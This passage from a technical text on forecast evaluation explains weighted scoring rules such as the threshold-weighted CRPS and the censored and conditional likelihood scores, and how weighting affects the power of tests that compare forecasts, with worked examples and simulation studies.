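where Q(α) is the forecast's quantile at level α and ρ_α the quantile penalty defined earlier. It is proper because the penalty at each level is proper. A weight of 1 for levels above 0.9 and 0 elsewhere concentrates the comparison on the top tenth of each forecast.

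That region depends on the forecast, as Holzmann and Klar note. In the temperature example, the score covers A's narrow forecast from its 90% quantile of 22.6 °C upwards, but B's wide forecast only from 26.1 °C upwards. Biegert and colleagues therefore consider the score less useful when the interest is in particular outcomes. It suits a user who always acts on the same quantile, such as a grid operator who holds enough reserve to cover demand nine times out of ten.

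### Conditioning on the region of interest

Outcome-weighted scores keep the weight on the outcome but also reweight the forecast, which makes them proper. Holzmann and Klar replace the forecast density f with f_w, which is proportional to w(x)f(x), and define the new score as w(y)S(f_w, y). With the indicator weight, f_w is the forecast given that the outcome exceeds r. The expected score is best when f_w equals the true distribution given that the outcome exceeds r. A forecast equal to the true distribution meets this condition, so the score is proper.

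If S is the CRPS, this is the outcome-weighted CRPS. In the four-member example, only the member at 27 °C exceeds the threshold, so the score is |27 − 26| = 1 for an outcome of 26 °C and 0 for any outcome below 25 °C. The ensemble of 19, 21, 23 and 25 °C has no member above 25 °C, so its score for an outcome of 26 °C is undefined. Allen therefore recommends outcome-weighted scores only if the weight is positive everywhere or the events of interest are not rare.

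If S is the logarithmic score, the result is the conditional likelihood score, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk introduced in 2011. For an upper tail it is

- 0 if y is below r, and
- −log(f(y)/(1 − F(r))) if y is r or more.

Conditioning discards the probability that the forecast gives to the region. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of exceeding r and one who gives 50% get the same score on every day if their densities above r have the same shape. Holzmann and Klar show that adding a proper score for the yes-or-no event "the outcome falls in the region" restores the missing information. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* notes that this construction, which covers the shape and the probability separately, does not include the threshold-weighted CRPS.<br>

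### Censoring

Another way to focus on a region is to censor, or treat all outcomes outside it as a single value. Censored data show that an outcome fell below r but not where. Unlike conditioning, censoring keeps the probability of the region. For A's forecast and r = 25 °C, conditioning scales the 0.6% probability above 25 °C up to 100%, while censoring leaves it at 0.6% and puts the other 99.4% on one point.

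Applying the logarithmic score to the censored forecast and outcome gives the censored likelihood score, also by Diks and colleagues. For an upper tail it is

- −log F(r) if y is below r, and
- −log f(y) if y is r or more.

de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, show that censoring works in the same way for any strictly proper score. Applied to the CRPS with a single tail, it gives the threshold-weighted CRPS, since clipping at r is censoring with r as the single value. The censored likelihood score also has a special place in testing, because under certain conditions it yields the most powerful test of what two forecasts say about a region.

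Some forecasts are censored at a fixed horizon. A river model that runs 168 hours ahead cannot forecast when a flood will start if it starts later than that, so its forecast of the waiting time is known only up to 168 hours. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, recommend threshold-weighted scores for such forecasts. These scores can be computed with all later times set to 168 hours, so the missing part of the forecast does not affect them.

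### When the weighted scores disagree

The example with A and B shows how much the choice of weighted score can matter. The true temperature distribution again has mean 21 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, so the chance of a maximum above 25 °C is 9.1%. A forecasts 0.6% and B forecasts 15.9%. The table gives the scores for r = 25 °C on an ordinary day, on a hot day and on average over many days.

| Score | 23 °C: A | 23 °C: B | 26 °C: A | 26 °C: B | Average: A | Average: B |
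|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.994 | 0.767 | 0.127 | 0.130 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0 | 0 | 1.030 | 1.245 | 0.167 | 0.130 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.006 | 0.173 | 6.112 | 3.086 | 0.636 | 0.454 |

A has a slightly better average threshold-weighted CRPS than B, although B's unweighted CRPS is better by 0.126 degrees and A almost rules out hot days. This happens because the CRPS compares probabilities by their absolute rather than relative difference. At 28 °C, A is off by about 1 percentage point and B by 3. B scores 0.029 degrees worse than A on each of the many ordinary days, which slightly outweighs its average advantage of about 0.25 degrees on the few hot days.

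The censored likelihood score clearly favours B because the logarithm depends on ratios of probabilities. A's probability of a hot day is too small by a factor of about 15, while B's is too large by a factor of less than 2. This score may be the better guide for a user who would be badly harmed by an event that the forecast had given almost no chance.

On the 26 °C day, the conditional likelihood score favours A because, among temperatures above 25 °C, A's density is concentrated just above the threshold. Because the score is conditional on the temperature exceeding 25 °C, it does not account for the low probability A gave to a hot day.

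### Which scores are localizing

Holzmann and Klar call a weighted score localizing if it depends on a forecast only through its density where the weight is positive. Two forecasts with the same density there get the same score for every outcome. The outcome-weighted scores, including the conditional likelihood score, are localizing by construction, and so is the censored likelihood score. The definition does not apply to the quantile-weighted CRPS, because it weights probability levels rather than outcomes.

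The threshold-weighted CRPS is localizing for a single tail because F(x), for every x above r, is 1 minus the probability beyond x and so depends only on the density above r. Holzmann and Klar also prove that the score is strictly locally proper for a single tail, meaning that a forecast gets the best expected score only if it matches the true distribution throughout the tail. The conditional likelihood score is not strictly locally proper, because a forecast with twice the true density throughout the tail also gets the best expected score.

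The threshold-weighted CRPS is not localizing for an interval, because forecasts with the same density in the interval can score differently. Suppose a central bank wants to compare two forecasters' predictions of inflation between 1% and 3%. Both spread a probability of 0.6 evenly over this range. The first puts the remaining 0.4 below 1% and the second puts it above 3%. Their densities are identical inside the range, but the first forecaster's distribution function rises from 0.4 to 1 there and the second's rises from 0 to 0.6. If inflation turns out to be 3.5%, the first forecaster scores 1.04 and the second 0.24.

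The difference arises because clipping moves outcomes below 1% to 1% and outcomes above 3% to 3%, so the score still depends on which side an outcome fell. Allen and colleagues prove that the score is localizing only if the transformation sends all outcomes of zero weight to the same point. A weight that is positive on both tails and zero between them meets this condition, because the transformation sends the whole middle range to one point.

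de Punder and colleagues offer a localizing alternative for intervals. Their censored CRPS adds up the probability outside the interval and divides it between the two ends in fixed shares, which are the same for every forecaster. An outcome outside the interval gets the average of the scores at the two ends, weighted by the same shares. With equal shares, both inflation forecasters score 0.56 whenever inflation falls outside the range, on either side.

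Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. A central bank that would respond in opposite ways to 0% and 5% inflation has good reason to prefer the forecaster who predicted the correct side, and de Punder and colleagues accept that non-localizing scores can have this kind of advantage. The threshold-weighted CRPS with an interval weight is still proper, so forecasters can't expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs.

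## Whether weighting can raise power

Whether weighting the score raises the test's power depends on where the two forecasts disagree. In the simplest cases, weighting either leaves power unchanged or lowers it. Analysts often hope for a gain because, if only floods matter, leaving out ordinary river levels ought to remove noise.

### Forecasts that agree outside the region

Suppose A and B give the same probabilities to all values below a threshold r and differ only above it. For an outcome y, the score difference is

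d = ∫ [(F_A(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² − (F_B(x) − 1{x ≥ y})²] dx.

The two distribution functions are equal at every x below r, so the bracket is zero there whatever the outcome. Only the integral from r upwards remains, which is the difference between the two threshold-weighted scores with the indicator weight. The weighted and unweighted differences are therefore identical in every case, so they have the same mean, standard deviation and t statistic.

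The logarithmic score behaves in the same way. If y is below r, the two forecasts have equal densities at y and equal probabilities F(r), so the logarithmic and censored likelihood scores both give a difference of zero. If y is r or more, both scores compare the same two densities.

When two forecasts disagree everywhere, the score difference d is the sum of a part from below the threshold r and a part from above it. The indicator weight drops the lower part, and it can raise power only by doing so. This helps if the lower part favours the wrong forecaster or adds more noise than evidence.

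Suppose the outcome is standard normal and a user cares only about values above the median. Forecast A is correct below the median, but its upper half is too wide by a small fraction ε. Forecast B has the same error in its lower half instead. Their expected CRPS values are equal, so the unweighted test favours B in only about 2.5% of samples, however many cases there are. If the score gives weight only to the upper half, only A's error counts. Then δ is about 0.071ε² and σ about 0.196ε, and the test reaches 80% power with 60/ε² cases, or about 1,500 for ε = 0.2.

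If B had made no error, the unweighted test would also have needed 1,500 cases, because A and B would agree below the median. Weighting restores the power that the unweighted test loses because of B's irrelevant error.

Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*, give a similar example with two forecasts, one wrong only in the left tail and the other only in the right tail. With 100 cases and a focus on the right tail, the censored likelihood score favours the first forecast about 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the logarithmic score.

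### Weighting when one forecast is correct

The result is different if B is correct everywhere and A's mean is too high by μ standard deviations. An earlier section showed that the unweighted CRPS test then needs about 33/μ² cases for 80% power. With an upper-tail weight, the expected loss is the squared gap between the distribution functions, summed from r upwards. For small μ the gap at x is about μφ(x), so

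δ ≈ μ² ∫ φ(x)² dx (from r upwards) = 0.282 μ² [1 − Φ(r√2)].

The factor √2 appears because φ² has the shape of a normal density with variance ½.

For the variance, let q = 1 − Φ(r) be the probability of the tail, and let V = 1 − Φ(y) be the probability of an outcome higher than the observed one. V is uniform between 0 and 1. On a single case, the two squared gaps at x differ by about 2μφ(x)(1{x ≥ y} − Φ(x)). Integrating this from r upwards gives

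d ≈ 2μ · min(V, q) + a constant.

All outcomes below the threshold have V above q, so they all give the same d. The mean of min(V, q) is q − q²/2 and the mean of its square is q² − 2q³/3. Its variance is therefore q³/3 − q⁴/4, and

σ² ≈ μ² (4q³/3 − q⁴).

When q = 1, this equals μ²/3, the unweighted value. The sample-size formula n ≈ 7.85σ²/δ² then gives the last two columns of the table.

| Weight on | q | δ/μ² | σ/μ | Cases for 80% power | Cases if μ = 0.2 |
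|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values | 1 | 0.282 | 0.577 | 33/μ² | 820 |
| Above the median | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.323 | 41/μ² | 1,030 |
| Above one standard deviation | 0.159 | 0.0222 | 0.0685 | 75/μ² | 1,870 |
| Top 5% | 0.05 | 0.0028 | 0.0127 | 158/μ² | 3,950 |

At μ = 0.2, the test on the top 5% would need nearly eleven years of independent daily forecasts, compared with a little over two for the unweighted test.

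The top 5% requires fewer than twenty times as many cases, because a shift in the mean changes tail probabilities by a larger proportion. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations raises the forecast probability of exceeding the median by 8% and that of exceeding the 95% quantile by 22%.

These are large-sample figures for small errors, and in the tail the approximation becomes inaccurate at smaller errors. At μ = 0.5 the formula gives 632 cases for the top 5%, but numerical integration gives about 250 if A's mean is too high and about 1,600 if it is too low. A forecast that is too high by half a standard deviation gives the top 5% a probability of 12.6%, and one that is too low gives it 1.6%. The first needs fewer cases because the CRPS measures absolute errors in probability, and its error is larger. Both sample sizes are well above the 130 cases that the unweighted test needs. The calculation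 also treats d̄ as normal, and 250 cases contain only about 12 outcomes above the threshold, so the real power may differ noticeably.

### The Neyman–Pearson argument

Lerch and colleagues explain such losses with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the likelihood ratio test, which uses the sum of the unweighted logarithmic score differences, is the most powerful test of its size. A weighted score ignores part of the evidence that this test uses. Lerch and colleagues add that the optimality is robust, since small errors in either distribution reduce power only slightly.

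A Diebold–Mariano test on the logarithmic score uses the same statistic as the likelihood ratio test but a different critical value. The likelihood ratio test's null hypothesis is that A's forecast is true, whereas the Diebold–Mariano null hypothesis is that both forecasts have the same expected score.

In the mean-shift example, the logarithmic score difference has a standard deviation of μ per case. Its mean is μ²/2 if B is true and −μ²/2 if A is true. The likelihood ratio test has to distinguish these two means, which are μ² apart, and a one-sided 2.5% test needs about 7.85/μ² cases for 80% power. The Diebold–Mariano test has to distinguish μ²/2 from zero, which is half the distance, so it needs about 31/μ² cases. The fourfold increase comes from not assuming that either forecast is exactly right, and is unrelated to weighting.

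### A limit for every weight function

The lemma alone does not show that the logarithmic score is best for a Diebold–Mariano test, or how much a well-chosen weight could add to the power of a CRPS-based test. For the CRPS, a short argument settles both points when B is the true distribution.

1. If B is true, the mean of d is δ, the weighted squared gap between the two distribution functions. If A were true, the mean would be −δ, because the squared gap is the same in both directions.
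2. The mean of d therefore differs by 2δ between the two situations.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference can be at most σ√χ², where χ² = ∫ (f_A − f_B)²/f_B dx measures how far apart the two densities are.

Hence δ/σ is at most ½√χ² for any weight function. For a small mean shift μ, χ² is about μ², so the ratio is at most μ/2 and the test needs at least 31/μ² cases, which is exactly the number the logarithmic score needs. The unweighted CRPS needs 33/μ², so even the best weight could reduce the number of cases by only about 5%. For a small error ε in the spread, the minimum is 16/ε² cases, compared with 19/ε² for the unweighted CRPS.

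The weight w(x) = 1/φ(x) reaches both limits for small errors, because it makes the CRPS difference a multiple of the logarithmic score difference. This weight rises steeply towards both tails but keeps the whole range, whereas an indicator weight discards everything on one side of the threshold. So weighting can raise the power of a CRPS test a little even if B is correct, but an analyst would need to know the true density to choose the weight.

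### A different hypothesis for a user with a region of interest

Holzmann and Klar accept the Neyman–Pearson argument but reply that it concerns a different question. For a user who cares only about large losses, a forecast that is right in the tail and poor elsewhere is as useful as one that is right everywhere. They also point out that the forecasts Lerch and colleagues compare in their later experiments are all correct in the left tail, so ignoring that tail could not have raised power, as the agreement identity implies.

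de Punder and colleagues illustrate the point with a vase that holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes that the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue ball, and his friend Pam believes that it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's expected logarithmic score is better by 0.20 per draw, mainly because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, and if the score distinguishes only silver from not silver, his is better by 0.07.

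For a region of values from r upwards, Holzmann and Klar state the hypotheses as follows:

- Null hypothesis: the true density equals A's density everywhere in the region.
- Alternative: the true density equals B's density everywhere in the region.

Neither hypothesis specifies the shape of the true density below r, so each covers infinitely many distributions. But each fixes the total probability below r, since the density must integrate to 1.

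The null hypothesis allows any shape below r that the true distribution could have under the alternative, so the number of outcomes below r can be evidence for either hypothesis, but their pattern cannot. This reduces the problem to censored data, in which all outcomes below r become a single value. Applying the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the censored data gives the best test, and the logarithm of its likelihood ratio is the sum of the censored likelihood score differences.

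Holzmann and Klar proved that this test is more powerful than tests of the same form based on any other localizing score. Among all tests of the correct size, it also has the highest minimum power over all the shapes that the alternative allows. For a single observation, they showed that it is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no test of the same size has more power against any distribution in the alternative. They could not settle whether this holds for larger samples.

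De Punder and colleagues proved that weighting can raise power. Their generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma covers samples of any length, as well as time series in which the forecasts and the region change from case to case, as long as each region is determined by information available before its outcome.

The lemma does not extend to the conditional likelihood score, which ignores how much probability a forecast gives the region. Suppose there is one observation, and A gives the region a probability of 10% while B gives it 30%. If the two densities have the same shape inside the region, their conditional scores are equal for every outcome. A 5% test on these scores can then reject only at random, so its power is 5%. A test on the censored likelihood score can reject half of the time when the outcome falls in the region and never otherwise. Its size is 0.5 × 10% = 5% and its power is 0.5 × 30%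 = 15%.

### What carries over to the CRPS

The threshold-weighted CRPS is localizing for a single tail, so part of this theory applies to it. If the critical value comes from A's forecast, the test has the correct size and the same power whatever the true distribution is below r. But the test based on the censored likelihood score has at least as much power.

When B is right in the region, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit applied to censored densities gives the size of the gap for a Diebold–Mariano test. In the mean-shift example with small μ, the censored likelihood score needs about 38/μ² cases for the region above the median, 67/μ² for the region above one standard deviation and 136/μ² for the top 5%, compared with 41/μ², 75/μ² and 158/μ² for the CRPS. The CRPS therefore needs 7% more cases in the first region and 16% more in the last.

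The threshold-weighted CRPS is not localizing when the weight is on an interval. The rejection rate of a test that uses it can then depend on whether the outcomes outside the interval fell above or below it, so the theorems do not cover this case. They do cover the censored CRPS that de Punder and colleagues propose for intervals. The unweighted CRPS has the same problem for any region. To guarantee the size of a test of the region hypotheses, an analyst would have to find the worst case over every possible shape of the distribution outside the region, which Holzmann and Klar call generally infeasible.

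The theorems also assume that one of the forecasts is exactly right in the region. In practice both are usually wrong there, which the Diebold–Mariano null hypothesis allows because it requires only that their expected scores be equal. De Punder and colleagues note that when both are wrong, a most powerful test generally doesn't exist, which is a reason to consider scores other than the censored likelihood. They still expect censoring to give more power than conditioning because it retains more information, and they support this with simulations.

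### Estimated variances and empty tails

The optimal tests have critical values that come from a known distribution, while the Diebold–Mariano test uses a standard error estimated from the data. This estimate can be very inaccurate when the score is weighted to a region where observations are rare.

If no outcome in the sample exceeds r, the threshold-weighted CRPS penalizes each forecaster only for the probability placed above r. The forecaster who gives less probability to the tail therefore scores better, whether or not that forecast is correct. If the forecasts are also the same on every occasion, all n differences are equal, the estimated standard error is zero and t is infinite. If they vary a little, the standard error is small and t is very large. With 100 independent cases and r at the 99% quantile, 37% of samples contain no outcome above r.

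Lerch and colleagues describe this preference for lighter tails and suspect that it explains some of the apparent gains from weighting in their experiments. In another experiment, tests on two weighted scores rejected a true null hypothesis more than 5% of the time, which made their power seem to exceed the Neyman–Pearson limit at some thresholds.

*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a related result for interval forecasts, where a miss is an outcome outside the interval. If A's interval is narrower than B's and misses with probability p, the Diebold–Mariano test declares A better in at least (1 − p)ⁿ of samples of n cases, even if A is not better. If p is 1% and there are 20 cases, that is at least about 82%. The paper also shows that when the expected number of misses is this small, every test with the correct size has almost no power, so the extra rejections by the Diebold–Mariano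 test are errors.

An analyst can guard against this by counting the outcomes in the region before running the test. If there are only a handful, a significant result in favour of the lighter-tailed forecast is weak evidence that this forecast is better.

### Forecasts that differ in the far tail

Even a very long record may not be enough to compare how well two forecasts predict the most extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show that using several scoring rules together does not avoid this problem, and note that weighted scores share it.

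Such a forecast is easy to construct for the CRPS. Suppose the truth G is standard normal, and A forecasts a mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to G and weight ε to a heavy-tailed distribution H. A's distribution function then differs from the true one by ε(H − G), so the expected loss is ε² times the squared distance between H and G. However small ε is, H accounts for nearly all of the probability A gives to sufficiently extreme outcomes.

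If H is Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and ε = 0.1, A's probability of an outcome above 5 is about 1,300 times too high. But its expected CRPS is only 0.00005 worse than the true distribution's 0.564, and a test would need about 31,000 independent cases, or 86 years of daily forecasts, for 80% power. With ε = 0.01, it would need about three million cases, and the probability of an outcome above 5 would still be about 130 times too high.

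Raising the threshold does not solve this. With r = 5 the score would ignore ordinary outcomes, but under the true distribution an outcome above 5 occurs only about once in 3.5 million cases. With any fixed threshold, the score also evaluates only a fixed part of the distribution, which need not show how the tail behaves further out (*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, 2026). That paper focuses on the tail index, a number that describes how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. It proposes dividing the outcomes above a threshold by that threshold and scoring the ratios, with a threshold that moves further into the tail. In the limit, the distribution of these ratios depends only on the tail index.

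Allen and colleagues assess calibration instead. They check whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and whether the amounts by which they exceed it follow the distribution the forecasts give for those amounts.

They applied these checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical corrections of the same ensemble differed mainly in that one assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better but gave far too little probability to heavy rain. At thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, the tests of both frequency and size rejected them with p-values of practically zero.

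The extreme value forecasts did much better but did not pass every test. At 10 mm the p-values were 0.13 for frequency and 0.01 for size, and at 15 mm they were 0.04 and 0.83. These tests treat all the forecasts as independent, although neighbouring stations share weather, so the p-values are probably too small. The logistic forecasts failed by such a wide margin that dependence between stations is unlikely to explain their result.

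However, checking calibration in the tail does not rank forecasts. A forecaster who issued the long-run distribution of rainfall every day would pass both checks with no information about the next day's weather. Allen and colleagues suggest preferring the forecast that stays calibrated when the checks take more information into account, but this rule cannot rank two forecasts that both fail.

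## Simulated tests with weighted and unweighted scores

The results on power so far hold for large samples, or for forecasts that are exactly right in the region of interest. Simulations cover cases where samples are small or both forecasts are wrong. Researchers choose a true distribution, draw thousands of samples from it, run the Diebold–Mariano test on each sample and count the rejections in favour of each forecast. Weighting the score helped a great deal in some of these experiments, but in others it made no difference or made the test favour the worse forecast.

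### A sample that grows with the threshold

*Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2011), which introduced the conditional and censored likelihood scores, includes an experiment that seemed to show that power rises as the weight moves further into the tail. The outcomes are standard normal. One forecast is that same distribution, and the other is Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, which has heavier tails. The weight is 1 for values up to a threshold r in the left tail and 0 above it. The sample size n grows as r moves outwards, to keep the expected number of outcomes in the region at five, so n is 10 at r = 0, about 220 at r = −2 and about 3,700 at r = −3.

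Lerch and colleagues reran the experiment with 10,000 samples per threshold and two-sided 5% tests. The weighted tests again favoured the normal distribution more often as r moved outwards. But tests with unweighted scores on the same samples also gained power, and the logarithmic score did about as well as the weighted scores or better.

An unweighted score does not depend on r, so its power can rise only through an increase in n. For these two forecasts, numerical integration gives a signal-to-noise ratio δ/σ of 0.085 for the CRPS and 0.121 for the logarithmic score. The power formula then gives the following figures.

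| Threshold r | Cases n | Power, unweighted CRPS | Power, unweighted logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 32 | 7% | 10% |
| −2 | 220 | 24% | 43% |
| −2.5 | 805 | 67% | 93% |
| −3 | 3,704 | over 99% | over 99% |

An analyst with a fixed record cannot get more cases by choosing a more extreme threshold, so the useful comparison is between weighted and unweighted tests at the same n. The weighted tests had no clear advantage in that comparison.

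Lerch and colleagues repeated the comparison with one-sided tests. At extreme thresholds the unweighted logarithmic score had much more power than any weighted score, as expected from the Neyman–Pearson lemma when one forecast is true. Tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the conditional likelihood score seemed to exceed the Neyman–Pearson limit for r between 0 and 1, where the samples contain only 6 to 10 cases.

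### Two imperfect forecasts and an empty tail

The Neyman–Pearson argument needs one forecast to be true, so Lerch and colleagues also compared two wrong ones, with n fixed at 100. They used three distributions that are identical below zero:

- N is the standard normal distribution.
- T has the upper half of Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, so its right tail is heavy.
- M is an equal mixture of N and T.

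In one scenario, N is the true distribution and the test compares M with T. In the other, T is the true distribution and the test compares M with N. M is the better forecast in both scenarios under any proper score, because it is halfway between the other forecast and the true distribution. The weight is 1 for values at or above r.

When r is zero or less, the threshold-weighted and unweighted CRPS give identical tests, because the forecasts agree below zero. As r increased above zero with N as the truth, tests on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favoured M increasingly often. With T as the truth, the rejections in favour of M fell to zero, and tests on the same two scores increasingly favoured N, the worse forecast.

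The reason is the preference for light tails described in the previous section. Every outcome below r gives the same score difference in favour of the lighter tail, so if no outcome exceeds r, t is infinite.

The heavier-tailed forecast can win only if enough outcomes exceed r. Suppose k of the n outcomes do, and each favours the heavier tail by the same amount. If we ignore the small penalty on the other cases, the test statistic is

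t = √(k(n − 1)/(n − k)).

With n = 100, t is at most 1.75 for k = 3 and 2.03 for k = 4. Variation among the k differences lowers t, as does the penalty on the other cases. The test can therefore favour the heavier tail only if at least four outcomes exceed r, however far out they are, but it can favour the lighter tail when none do.

The probabilities of these events put limits on the rejection rates of the threshold-weighted CRPS test, if an infinite t counts as a rejection.

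| Threshold r | N true: no outcome above r | T true: no outcome above r | T true: four or more above r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.3% | 84% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 14% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 44% | 0.9% |

If N is true and r = 3, the test favours the better forecast in at least 87% of samples, which looks like high power. If T is true and r = 4, it favours the worse forecast in at least 44% of samples and the better one in at most 0.9%. Both results occur because the test favours forecasts with light tails.

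The conditional likelihood score failed in a different way. It is zero for both forecasts whenever the outcome is below r, so if every outcome in a sample is below r, all the score differences are zero and the test cannot reject. Its rejection rate fell towards zero in both scenarios.

Lerch and colleagues had designed these scenarios to benefit the weighted scores, and they concluded that weighting still gave no consistent gain in power.

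### Errors in opposite tails

Holzmann and Klar designed experiments in which the forecasts also err outside the region of interest, so that weighting can remove irrelevant errors. The true distribution is again standard normal, the sample size is 100, and the weight covers values from r upwards. They ran a two-sided 5% Diebold–Mariano test and a one-sided 2.5% signed-rank test on each sample.

The main experiment resembles the example in the previous section. One forecast is correct above zero and has a heavy left tail from a rescaled t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the other is its mirror image. Tests on the CRPS and the logarithmic score again favoured each forecast in about 2.5% of samples, while the weighted tests favoured the forecast with the correct right half increasingly often as r rose from far in the left tail to above zero.

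The weighted scores gained power at different rates. The conditional likelihood score gained power fastest at first but lost it at high thresholds, where few outcomes remain. The penalized weighted likelihood score, a variant by Pelenis that also takes the probability of the region into account, gained power as fast without this loss. In the Diebold–Mariano test, the censored likelihood score gained power sooner than the threshold-weighted CRPS.

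In a variant, each forecast blends the normal and the heavy-tailed distribution in proportions that shift smoothly around zero instead of switching sharply there, so neither forecast is exactly right anywhere. The results for 100 cases were much the same. Rejections in favour of the forecast with the wrong right tail started at about 2.5% and fell to zero for the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score.

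Holzmann and Klar also increased n with r so that ten outcomes were always expected above r, which required 20 cases at r = 0 and 440 at r = 2. All the weighted scores, including the conditional likelihood score, gained power at high thresholds. Part of this gain must come from the larger samples, as in the experiment with five expected outcomes.

Another experiment compares the correct forecast with one whose only error is a heavy left tail. Weighting lowers power here because raising the threshold r removes more of that error from the score. For r ≥ 0, the two forecasts are identical in the weighted region, so a localizing score gives a difference of zero in every case. This loss of power is intended, since a user who cares only about positive values has no reason to prefer either forecast.

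In all of these experiments, the true distribution is normal and the correct forecast has the lighter right tail. Samples with no outcomes above the threshold therefore add rejections in favour of the correct forecast. With 100 cases, 54% of samples have no outcome above 2.5, so the high rejection rates at extreme thresholds partly reflect the test's preference for light tails. The gain at moderate thresholds is more convincing because more outcomes are expected above the threshold, about 16 at r = 1.

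### Why the signed-rank test rejects so often

In the experiment with gradual blends, the signed-rank test rejected in favour of the right forecast much more often than the Diebold–Mariano test. This is mostly because the score difference is constant for observations below r, so it is a weak reason to use the signed-rank test with weighted scores.

Every outcome below r gives the same score difference, in favour of the lighter tail. If m of 100 outcomes fall below r, the ranks of their differences add up to at least m(m + 1)/2. Under the null hypothesis the rank sum has mean 2,525 and standard deviation 291, so a one-sided 2.5% test rejects once the sum exceeds about 3,095. With m = 79 the sum is at least 3,160, so the test rejects.

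The signed-rank test therefore favours the lighter-tailed forecast whenever at least 79 of the 100 outcomes fall below r, whatever the other outcomes are. With r at the 90% quantile of the true distribution, this happens in practically every sample, and would even if the heavier-tailed forecast were exactly right. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because the proportion below r stays the same while the evidence against symmetry accumulates.

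The signed-rank test is thus unsuitable for threshold-weighted or censored scores when r is in the tail. In Holzmann and Klar's experiments, it happened to reject in favor of the better forecast.

### Three ways to weight the CRPS

Allen and colleagues used the pair of gradual blends to compare several weighted versions of the CRPS. They drew 100 outcomes from a standard normal distribution, represented each forecast by 100 random draws, like an ensemble, and repeated the test 1,000 times for each threshold. The test on the unweighted CRPS again favoured each forecast in about 2.5% of repetitions.

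The threshold-weighted CRPS distinguished the forecasts well, and rejections in favour of the correct upper tail generally increased with the threshold. The outcome-weighted CRPS, which conditions each forecast on exceeding r, performed poorly at high thresholds because it uses only the outcomes above r. At r = 2, a sample of 100 contains about two such outcomes. Adding a Brier score for the event "the outcome exceeds r" restored much of the lost power, since every case contributes to that score.

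They also tested a new version, the vertically re-scaled CRPS. Ordinary clipping moves every value below r to r. With an indicator weight, the re-scaled score instead moves these values to a fixed centre, for which they chose 0. If r is positive, the transformed forecast distribution is flat between 0 and r, and its squared gap from the outcome's step there is (p − 1{y ≥ r})², where p is the forecast probability of exceeding r. The score is therefore

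re-scaled CRPS = threshold-weighted CRPS + r × Brier score for exceeding r.

Centring the score at zero gives extra weight to whether the threshold is exceeded and relatively less to the shape of the tail. This version had somewhat less power than the threshold-weighted CRPS, and Allen and colleagues concluded that the centre should be close to the threshold. The extra weight also depends on where the scale has its zero. For a threshold of 25 °C, the Brier score is multiplied by 25, but by 298 if the temperatures are in kelvin.

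The study was repeated for pairs of variables with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several dimensions by using distances between points. When the region of interest is all pairs whose sum is at least r, one way to clip is to move each outside point perpendicularly onto the boundary line. This gave barely more power than the unweighted score. The moved points keep their positions along the line, so the score still depends on differences between outcomes that the user does not care about. Moving all outside points to a single point on the line made the score localizing and gave more power.

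### More outcomes in the region

In the Monte Carlo study by de Punder and colleagues, far more outcomes fall in the region. They drew 10,000 samples per setting and ran one-sided 5% tests in both directions. They simulated each pair of forecasts twice, with each forecast in turn as the true distribution, which reveals any built-in preference for light tails.

The first simulation used 500 standard normal outcomes to check the size of the tests. The two forecasts were normal with means of −0.2 and 0.2, so they were equally wrong, and the weight covered an interval around zero. All the tests, including those on the threshold-weighted CRPS, rejected about as often as they should.

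They then returned to the normal distribution and Student's t with five degrees of freedom, with the weight on the left tail below r and the sample size set so that 20 outcomes were expected there. At r = −2 under the normal distribution, this takes about 880 cases. Tests on the censored scores, which for a single tail include the threshold-weighted CRPS, almost never favoured the wrong forecast, whichever one was true. Tests on the conditional scores sometimes did, mainly for r around −1.

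This is consistent with the wrong-direction rejections that Lerch and colleagues found. The probability that a region contains no outcomes is about two in a billion if 20 are expected there, 0.7% if five are expected, and 37% if one is expected.

The experiment also compared the threshold-weighted CRPS with a combination that Holzmann and Klar proposed, which adds a score for the yes-or-no event to the conditional CRPS. The threshold-weighted CRPS had more power for most thresholds below −1.5 when the truth was normal, but the combination had more power below about −2.2 when the truth was t-distributed. De Punder and colleagues attribute most of the combination's power in the far tail to the yes-or-no score, since the conditional CRPS alone had little there. The censored likelihood score generally had the highest power.

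In another experiment the conditional scores failed almost completely. The forecasts were two Laplace distributions, which decline exponentially on both sides of a centre. The first was centred at −1 with scale 1 and the second at 1 with scale 1.1. Their tails below −1 have nearly the same shape, but the chance of an outcome below −2 is 18% under the first forecast and 3% under the second. With 20 outcomes expected in the region, the censored scores had far more power than the conditional ones for thresholds below −1. The conditional scores also favoured the wrong forecast in up to 10% of samples, which the censored scores did not do.

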